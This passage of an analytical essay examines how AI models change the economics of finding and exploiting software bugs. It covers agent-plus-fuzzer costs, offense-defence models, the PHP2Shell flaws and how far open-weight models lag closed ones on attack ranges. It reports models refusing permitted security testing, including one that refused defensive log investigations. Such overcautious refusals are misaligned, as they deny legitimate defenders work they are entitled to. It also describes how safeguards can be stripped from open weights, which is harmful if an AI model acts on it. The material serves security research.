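Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, is more hopeful. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes him as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Old code does contain a finite number of bugs, but developers keep adding new code, which is probably why OSS-Fuzz still finds bugs after thousands of sessions. Defenders would therefore have to search each change as well, as Mozilla plans to do.

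Cheaper tokens help less than a model that can easily find new kinds of bugs. In April 2026, Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for a later model, a cut of 68%. If token use stayed the same, a $20,000 search would cost $6,400. Spending the savings on more runs would double the number of runs only about 1.6 times. On a log-linear curve where each doubling adds four bugs, that would find six or seven more.

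The price of finding one particular bug can fall much faster. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven models on a single serious flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best earlier model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. By comparison, leading fuzzers have run on V8 for a week without causing a crash. But Xint, which sells automated security testing, already knew the flaw was there. Finding the next unknown flaw in V8 could cost far more than $4.24.

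### Agents that use fuzzers

In practice, the choice is often between a fuzzer alone and a fuzzer with an AI model. Mozilla built its agent system on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes agents that mark suspicious places in the code and combine this with coverage-guided fuzzing. The agents found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects that OSS-Fuzz already covered, and maintainers have confirmed 26 of them.

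Combining a fuzzer with a language model can also be cheaper than using the model alone. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a fuzzer for PDF readers that uses a language model for part of the work, and compares it with a simple method in which the model writes every test itself.

| Model | Fuzzer with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $61 | $76 |
| o3-mini | $73 | $157 |
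| Claude | $92 | $175 |

The combined system also explored more code and found more vulnerabilities. It produced 3 to 20 tests per second, while the model alone took at least a minute per test. The models are old and the AI-only method was basic, so a current agent that runs its own experiments might do much better. Still, the result shows that using a model to write every test is wasteful when a cheap program can produce most of them.

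Agents can also reduce the human labour that fuzzing requires. Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a custom fuzzing system for zlib, a common compression library, in one day, which would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. The Ubuntu campaign's price of four cents per bug leaves out this kind of labour. Where people have to write a fuzzing set-up by hand, AI could therefore lower the full cost of a campaign even if the fuzzer runs no faster.

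### What exploit prices suggest

Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that exploits have become more valuable, although one might expect them to lose value if AI had made all bugs cheap to find. The highest price that brokers offer for an exploit rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019, and is now between $7 million and $9 million. Vlcek thinks AI has made shallow bugs nearly worthless because everyone with the same model finds the same ones, while bugs that only one party knows about have become more valuable. He also argues that each improvement in tools reveals harder bugs that earlier tools could not find.

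Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities and benefits if customers believe that ordinary models aren't enough. His article ends by recommending that system.

These prices don't show whether AI has made bugs cheaper to find. The top offers are for complete attacks on modern smartphones that need no action from the victim. Such an attack usually has to combine several flaws and get past several defences, so its price can rise as phones become harder to attack, even if individual bugs become cheaper to find. Growing demand may also have raised prices. The rate of price growth shows no clear effect of AI in either direction. The top price grew by about 19% a year from 2016 to 2019 and, if the current range is for 2026, has grown by 16% to 20% a year since 2019.

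An earlier AISLE article, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), argued that small, cheap models are good enough for much of the detection work, and that scanning everything with them can make up for their weaknesses. The two articles are compatible if cheap models find the common bugs but the rare, valuable ones still need something better. In that case, no single price trend would describe all bug discovery. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) expect even building exploits to become "increasingly commoditized" as models like Mythos Preview spread (*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). If they are right, top prices should eventually fall, or at least stop rising, unless better defences keep pace.

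### The missing curve

A proper comparison of agents with fuzzers would require a curve of new, confirmed bugs against spending, for one model on one fixed version of a program. No such curve appears to be public. A campaign total gives only one point on the curve, so it doesn't show how the number of bugs found changes with spending.

Suppose that Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD found 40 bugs for $20,000, an average of $500 each. The cost of finding more depends on how discoveries grow with the number of runs. If they came at a steady rate, another thousand runs would find 40 more bugs at $500 each. If they grew log-linearly from the first run onwards, the thousand runs amounted to about ten doublings, with four new bugs in each. Another thousand runs would be one more doubling and would find only four more bugs, at $5,000 each.

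Companies that run these campaigns could narrow down the cost of finding another bug without paying for more runs. The method Böhme borrowed from ecology needs only a record of how many runs found each bug. If 30 of the 40 bugs had turned up in just one run each, the next run would have about a 30 in 1,000 chance of finding a new one, and a new bug would cost about $670. If only five had turned up in just one run each, a new bug would cost about $4,000. The estimate assumes that the next run is much like the earlier ones, so a company that searched the most promising files first would have to calculate it separately for each group of files.

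## Does extra computing power help attackers more than defenders?

Extra computing power doesn't automatically favour either side, because attackers and defenders can buy the same tokens and use them to look for bugs. In theory, it helps attackers more while both sides have found only a few of the bugs, and defenders more once both sides have found most of them. But defenders also have to fix what they find, and much of that work doesn't get faster with more tokens.

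### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers don't. Suppose a program has N vulnerabilities, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If each side's finds are a random selection, the expected number of zero-days is:

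zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

The table shows the result for a program with ten vulnerabilities when both sides find the same number.

| Vulnerabilities found by each side | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different bugs, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once each side finds more than half of the bugs, the defender's extra discoveries remove more zero-days than the attacker's extra discoveries add. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same rise and fall in a model of a ground invasion, where the defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to fill them.

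The model assumes that discoveries rise in proportion to effort, that nobody adds new bugs, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern still holds with diminishing returns and correlated discoveries. Correlation favours the defender, and they suggest that automated tools may produce more correlated discoveries than human searchers do.

Diminishing returns could still keep defenders from reaching the point where they do best. Suppose a program has 80 bugs and each doubling of spending finds four more. Finding the first 40 takes ten doublings, and finding the other 40 takes another ten. Attackers do best when each side has found half the bugs, and defenders do best when each has found them all. To get from the first point to the second, both sides would have to spend about a thousand times as much. A better model could reduce the spending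 needed, but developers also keep adding bugs. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders can find a large majority of their vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear.

### The race between patches and exploits

In this model, a bug stops being useful to an attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone first has to write a patch, and the owners of affected systems have to install it. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models these delays using earlier studies of patches and exploits.

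Lohn and Jackson looked at the 22% of vulnerabilities that become public before a patch exists. Their fitted curve implies that developers write half of the missing patches within about 10 days. Installation is much slower, with half of affected systems still unpatched after about 100 days. Exploits also take time to appear. When they combined the three delays, the share of systems that were unpatched while an exploit existed peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year.

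Writing patches instantly would barely change this result, because installation causes most of the delay, but writing exploits instantly would make it much worse. At Lohn and Jackson's installation rate, if an exploit and a patch appeared on the same day, 95% of systems would still be exposed after a week and 81% after a month. If owners installed patches five times faster, the figures would be 78% and 35%. Lohn and Jackson's rate comes from a 2015 study and may be too slow for software that now updates itself. Even so, AI has probably sped up exploit writing more than patch installation.

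Lohn and Jackson also modelled the search for bugs. In their equation, the number of new vulnerabilities found per week falls over time:

new vulnerabilities per week = C / t^α

Here t is the number of weeks spent searching, C is the initial rate, and α measures how quickly discoveries slow down. The total approaches a limit if α is above 1 and keeps growing if α is below 1. They used values of 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for people in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report bugs. The log-linear growth that Böhme and Falk measured corresponds to an α of 1, the boundary between these two cases.

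If AI agents resemble the people in the bounty programme, doubling a long search finds about 50% more bugs, and defenders never reach the point at which Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve falls to zero. Lohn and Jackson therefore warn that a more creative search tool could help attackers by giving them a steady supply of vulnerabilities. A tool that is only faster might help defenders more, because they could use it to remove the easy bugs before release. Any program has a finite number of bugs, so discoveries must eventually slow, but Lohn and Jackson expected this could take many years.

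Their third model covers phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages. Sending more messages can reduce an attacker's chance of success. With their baseline figures, the chance of an undetected break-in peaks at 28% with 26 messages. By the same formula, 100 messages would give only about 8%, because somebody would probably report one. AI that writes as persuasively as a skilled human attacker raises the peak to 84%, and an automatic detector that catches a quarter of the messages brings it back to 28%.

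### One experiment on both attack and defence

Kassianik and colleagues made the most direct comparison of spending on attack and defence, testing models on both kinds of work with the same basic agent. The offensive tasks were the 39 challenges in Cybench, which each model attempted three times. The defensive tasks were 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a public contest run by the log-analysis company Splunk. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that monitors an organisation's systems.) The agents had to search logs from two simulated incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection, and work out what had happened. They earned points for correct answers, but fewer if they needed hints.

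For each completed run, Kassianik and colleagues calculated what the score would have been with a limit of $0.80 per attempt instead of $2.10.

| Model | Attack tasks, $0.80 to $2.10 | Log investigation, $0.80 to $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.4% | 73.0% to 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.1% | 74.1% to 81.0% |

Two of the models gained far more on attack, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence. Some of the differences arose because GPT-5.5 on attack and Opus 4.8 on defence already scored above 90% at 80 cents, which left little room to improve.

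Kassianik and colleagues also ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on the log investigations with the spending limit doubled to $4.20 per attempt. Its score moved from 73.0% to 73.9%, with a 95% interval for the change of −4.9 to +6.9 points. Raising the limit made no clear difference, but this is little evidence of what would happen if the agent spent twice as much, because the model hardly used the extra money. Its total cost over 93 attempts fell from $43.50 to $39.29, or from about 47 cents per attempt to 42. A separate limit of 250 messages ended 14 of the attempts under the higher spending limit.

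Kassianik and colleagues think that extra spending on the logs often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the important evidence. Opus 4.8 got the highest score with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 under the $2.10 limit and scored about 21 points lower. Choosing the right search seems to have mattered more than searching many times.

The defensive data are also old and public. With only the questions and no tools, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. Models may have learned some of the answers in training, and a larger budget does not help with a question that a model can answer from memory. For 23 of the 31 questions, agents also received facts from earlier parts of the investigation, which a real investigator would have had to find.

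As on the attack tasks, the costs leave out infrastructure. They also leave out log searches and the time analysts would spend reviewing the answers. Security teams pay for all of these, so a longer investigation would cost more than the study's figures show.

Even if the difference is real, it applies to only one kind of defence, which is investigating logs after a possible attack. A developer who looks for vulnerabilities before release does much the same work as an attacker and gets the same kind of checkable feedback, so both should benefit similarly from extra computing power. The Cybench curve is arguably as relevant to this kind of defence as to attack. Mozilla's search of Firefox and OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel were both defensive, and both found many bugs.

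### Security as a spending contest

If finding bugs scales the same way for attackers and defenders, security might depend on who spends more. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) argues that defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend using them. Breunig compares this to cryptocurrency's proof of work, where success depends on how much computation a participant performs. His evidence is AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, where models were still making progress at 100 million tokens.

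Breunig puts the cost of each attempt at $12,500 by pricing all 100 million tokens as output. But most of an agent's tokens are input, which costs a fifth as much, so the true cost was probably much closer to $2,500, even without discounts for stored text. The test also measured progress through a deliberately vulnerable network, so it doesn't show how many new bugs the same money would find in well-tested software.

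Whether outspending an attacker is enough depends on how similar the two sides' discoveries are. Suppose the defender has found 40 of the 80 bugs in the earlier example. If both sides find bugs in the same order, Breunig's rule holds exactly. An attacker who spends less than the defender finds nothing new, and one who spends twice as much finds four new bugs. If their discoveries are unrelated, an attacker with 1/32 of the defender's budget still finds 20 bugs, about ten of which the defender hasn't found. In practice, the two sides' discoveries are probably partly related, so outspending attackers reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

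The programmer antirez objects to the proof-of-work comparison because enough computation is guaranteed to solve a proof-of-work problem, whereas repeated runs of a model searching code eventually stop producing useful new ideas. At that point, the limit is the model's intelligence. His example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found. In his informal tests, weaker models sometimes flagged suspicious code nearby but didn't understand how the problems combined into a serious flaw. He concludes that better models, and faster access to them, will matter more than the amount of computation. His conclusion fits the larger pattern that a new model often finds bugs that extra runs of an older one missed.

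Defenders have other advantages that token counts don't measure. A company can read the source code of its own products, but attackers usually can't if the software is closed-source. One fix can protect everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker usually has to break into each target separately. Users of an open-source library can share the cost of searching it for vulnerabilities, although Breunig notes that attackers also have more reason to spend heavily on a library that many organisations use.

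Breunig expects developers to add a "hardening" phase after writing and reviewing their code, in which agents look for exploits until the money runs out. Extra computing power should help defenders most in this phase. If developers fix a bug before release, no user has to install a patch, and attackers never get the chance to exploit it. For software already in use, defenders must also check that the fix doesn't break anything, release it and get people to install it.

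### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer had noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had serious drawbacks. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work repeatedly stalled. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

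AI helped show how serious the problem was. On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit through an OpenAI programme. The programme gives open-source projects access to otherwise restricted security models, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). By 11 August, Calif had shown that attackers could exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. On 24 August, another firm, Wiz, reported a further way to exploit it.

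Calif needed 12 days to find the problem, but it took another 71 days to get a fix to the public. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the fix involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code, and the developers had to avoid breaking the many third-party PHP extensions. Between 1 July and mid-October, the security team also worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort reports, but a team member reads each one and tries to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Giving bug hunters more tokens can therefore slow this part of defence.

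The near-simultaneous reports suggest that searches with similar models can find the same bugs. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this correlation helps the defender, but only because a bug becomes useless to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. During the 71 days before the PHP patch, attackers with similar tools could have found the same flaw, and somebody may have done so. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patch's release. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks those attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently.

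The developers had planned to release the patches on 22 October. Two days earlier, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. The developers brought the release forward by a day. Many websites went offline as a precaution, and PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that governments across Europe disconnected servers.

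The mass attack that many people feared had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one research group had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation attempts from over 600 addresses. Attackers had also taken control of a researcher's decoy servers 35 times, but he had set them up in a way that made this easier. There was no confirmed break-in at a real organisation. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim when it couldn't confirm the connection.

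Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr told SC Media UK that the whole industry had spent the week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", yet no exploit worked reliably against servers in general. Another firm, Trail of Bits, said it had a private exploit that worked on standard configurations. So large budgets had probably produced a powerful exploit within days, but no attacker was known to be using one on a large scale. Whittaker partly credits the developers for sending patches to the largest web hosts before the public release, the kind of faster installation that Lohn and Jackson found most valuable.

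Later accounts disagree about how much damage followed. On 4 November, the headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an exploit that "ravages servers". Two weeks later, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the flaws "widely exploited". In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. The finding that there were no mass attacks therefore applies only to the first few days.

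The October patches didn't fix everything either. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes a flaw that became public two days after the October release and went unpatched for about four weeks.

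### How limits affect defenders

A limit on computing power that reduced both sides' discoveries equally would move them back along Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. In the example with ten vulnerabilities, reducing each side's discoveries from two to one lowers the expected number of zero-days from 1.6 to 0.9, but reducing them from eight to four raises the expected number from 1.6 to 2.4. The same limit could make software safer or more dangerous, depending on how much of the software defenders have already searched.

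Defenders may also be more likely than criminals to obey the limit. If both sides find four vulnerabilities, and a limit then cuts only the defender's discoveries to two, the expected number of zero-days rises from 2.4 to 3.2. But a moderate limit might not change much in either direction. On a log-linear curve where each doubling of compute finds four more bugs, halving a budget that finds 40 bugs loses only four.

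Restrictions on what models will do can have similar drawbacks. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused most attempts at the offensive tasks, and Claude Fable 5 refused all of them. A company testing its own software the same way would probably have met the same refusals. Fable 5 also refused at some point in 5 of its 93 log investigations, which were purely defensive.

After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the offensive tasks rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Its score on the log investigations fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, so verification may not explain all the change. Kassianik and colleagues warn that the run dates and the behaviour of OpenAI's service may also have differed. But the size of the increase suggests that the refusals had hidden most of what the model could do for a legitimate tester.

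A developer can try to avoid this problem by giving defenders access first, as OpenAI did with PHP. The head start has to last long enough for defenders to both find and fix the bugs, and for PHP, fixing them took almost six times as long as finding them.

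## How soon can the same ability be downloaded and run privately?

Early access to a closed model gives defenders an advantage only until attackers can download an open-weight model that is about as good. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models match closed ones on security work after 4 to 7 months, and the newest open model it has tested took about that long to catch up.

An open-weight release weakens both kinds of control. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, ban users, improve its safeguards after a problem and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. Users can then remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model where nobody monitors them. Rules on training also come too late for a model that people have already copied.

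Developers can train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Refusals barely affected AISI's tests in any case.

Openness also has benefits. An organisation can run an open model on its own systems without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it without the risk that a provider will change or discontinue it. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Defenders can use an open model to search their own code without showing it to anyone, and they avoid the refusals that Kassianik and colleagues met when they tested closed models on offensive tasks.

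The largest open models won't run on a home computer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so running the model privately requires a server with several AI chips. Many users instead pay a hosting company, which could monitor their use, but the developer can't make every host monitor its users.

### How AISI measured the lag

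AISI compares the release date of a new open model with that of the closed model that performs about as well. In the July study, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest 18 tasks suit a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest 8 require more than ten years' experience.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

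A limit of 2.5 million tokens could hide differences between models, because newer ones tend to gain more from large budgets. AISI therefore repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and its full suite of 96 tasks. Each open model matched the same closed model as before.

The lag was longer on cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for security even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on the range was more than seven months. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time.

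AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a security skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI didn't tune its agent for the open models, so it probably underestimates their ability slightly, and the true lag may be a little shorter.

Open models seem to have lagged further behind in security than in general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its index of general capability, using models released up to late 2025. AISI's estimate for security at that time was at least twice as long. The two organisations use different methods, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

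### Cheaper tokens and unfinished attacks

AISI also compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. The last column of the table covers only tasks that both models in the pair solved on every attempt.

| Closed and open model | Range run of 100 million tokens | Cost per task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

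Neither model failed these tasks, so the cost of failed runs doesn't reduce the savings in the last column. But the tasks are easy for both models. None of the four models finished The Last Ones, so the $1.19 paid for only part of an attack, and the cost of a complete one with V4-Pro is unknown.

AISI measures the lag at equal numbers of tokens, but an attacker may care more about equal spending. A run on Opus 4.6 costs $85, which would buy about 185 million tokens on GLM-5.2, less than one doubling of the token budget. The same money would buy about 7 billion tokens on DeepSeek V4-Pro, or six doublings. On AISI's illustrative curve for narrow tasks, six doublings would add more than 30 percentage points, but only for a model that can use the extra tokens. V4-Pro stalled early on the range, which suggests that it often can't use them.

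*AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says some cheaper models can now overtake leading ones if given more time. Six months earlier, he says, an open model on a long task "would just get lost". If he is right, the lag behind leading models is shorter at equal spending than at equal tokens, at least on some tasks.

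The prices in the table are for the developers' own services, where the developers can see what users do. Someone who wants to avoid being seen has to buy or rent hardware and keep it busy enough to justify the cost. The published token prices don't show how much more that would cost.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it later released the weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before the weights were due. Their preliminary assessment found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading closed models, which they tested with safeguards disabled (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

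K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 also finished the range in one of ten runs. Only closed models had finished it before.

The lag depends on how it is measured. By average steps completed, K3 was about five months behind, since its average was close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6. By first complete run, it was only about three months behind, because Claude Mythos Preview first finished the range in April. But K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, compared with 6 or 7 in ten for the best closed models, and the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 0.3% to 45%.

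K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and scores how far it gets towards running its own code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never ran its own code and scored only on earlier stages, such as reproducing a crash. The best models ran their own code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

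The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic blocks advanced offensive requests, so those answers would contain little about exploits. If so, blocking such requests also slows the spread of the skill to open models. But this is speculation, and K3's weakness didn't last long.

### Removing hacking data before release

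Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines an existing model. Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company traced this improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. Moonshot says it removed the security data from both stages for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

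Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the removal. In the company's internal test, an agent gets the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and three attempts to produce a working exploit. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's results for two other open models.

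| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points over K3, and removing the data lowered it by fewer than 10. Much of a model's exploit ability probably comes from general skill at coding and long tasks, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

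Even the loss of 9.5 points may be partly chance. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. If the test had 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal, a difference that could easily arise between two runs of the same model. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Moonshot hasn't released the unfiltered version. The results also don't show how much further training it would take to restore the lost ability, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further.

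Maier explains that Moonshot aims to keep its open releases from pushing the limit of what AI can do in attacks. The company doesn't claim to have made K3.1 Pro harmless. It also expects open models to help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. By Moonshot's figures, the released model is slightly weaker at exploits than one open model that already existed, while the unfiltered version would have been stronger. Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that came out three or more months earlier. But if it made that gap a rule for future releases, the rule would guarantee defenders only about three months before an open model could match the closed ones.

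### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the first independent test of the filtered model's abilities. AISI chose Mythos 5 to represent the best closed models of June 2026 and compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

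| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 runs complete | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | none of 10 |
| Zero Energy | none of 12 | none of 12 |

Doing Life is a 23-step attack on a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods turned off. In the first version, the agent starts inside the network. In the advanced version, it starts outside with no login details, and the machines have current security updates. On the first version, K3.1 Pro completed an average of 20 of the 23 steps and Mythos 5 completed 19. There were too few runs for AISI to rule out modest differences in either direction.

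K3.1 Pro's successful runs cost about $42 each. If failed runs cost the same, then including them brings the cost per success to about $140 on Doing Life and about $420 on the advanced version. Even under that assumption, the true cost per success on Doing Life could be anywhere from about $65 to $630, because only three of ten runs succeeded. Failed runs may well have cost more, since each could use up to 200 million tokens.

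AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so Moonshot's precautions didn't stop the public version from carrying out complete attacks. The test doesn't show whether an unfiltered version would have done better. AISI also didn't test exploit writing, the skill Moonshot used to measure the effect of its filtering.

Like AISI's earlier ranges, these had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers had also planted a route in both versions of Doing Life. Neither model could complete Zero Energy, which had no planted route. The two OpenAI models that solved it are closed, so the best closed models were still clearly ahead.

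### How much time the lag gives defenders

K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5. Its weights became available in November, making the lag about five months. AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held". In July, it had warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If those two models could have matched Mythos 5 on the new ranges, the lag should be counted from April, which makes it closer to seven months.

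This lag is too short for some defenders. In the PHP case, a fix was released 83 days after the audit began. With a four-month lag, website owners would have had about 40 days to install it before the same ability could be downloaded. At the slow installation rate that Lohn and Jackson used, about three quarters of systems would still have been unpatched by then. With a seven-month lag, the share would have been about 40%. The PHP fix was unusually difficult, and many systems now update faster. But the calculation also assumes that defenders can use a new closed model from the day of its release, and many have to wait for access.

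AISI expects open models to reach the level of today's best closed ones during 2027. If they stay 4 to 7 months behind, a model that can solve Zero Energy could be downloadable by about the middle of that year. The date depends on a few companies, any of which could release a strong model sooner, hold one back or stop publishing weights.

Defenders may also get little notice before a model's weights are released. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after announcing each model. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro on 8 December, about a month after the weights were due, so an organisation that waited for those results before strengthening its defences would have started too late.

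## Can rules on computing power limit offensive use?

Rules on computing power can affect who trains the strongest models and how many attacks someone can run at once. They can do very little about a single attack, because it needs too little computation to stand out. Governments have four main tools: thresholds on training compute, export controls on chips, identity checks on cloud customers, and reporting duties or caps on inference. Training thresholds, export controls and some identity checks are already law, but reporting duties and caps on inference are still proposals.

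### What training thresholds cover

The EU's AI Act presumes that models above its threshold of 10^25 training operations pose systemic risk. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations together with a revenue test to decide which developers must follow its transparency rules. A US executive order required reports on models above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it. None of these thresholds forbids training a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

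The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants much stricter limits, as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Developers would have to declare any training run above 10^22 operations and get approval for it. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23. The post-training limit is especially relevant to hacking, because Moonshot's Kimi model got much better at writing exploits during post-training.

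*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the threshold rules of the EU, the US and the UK and found that none imposes a duty tied to inference. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap because, as Ord notes, it requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. This affects how a developer assesses a model but doesn't limit how many tokens a customer later uses against a target.

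### Whether inference undermines the thresholds

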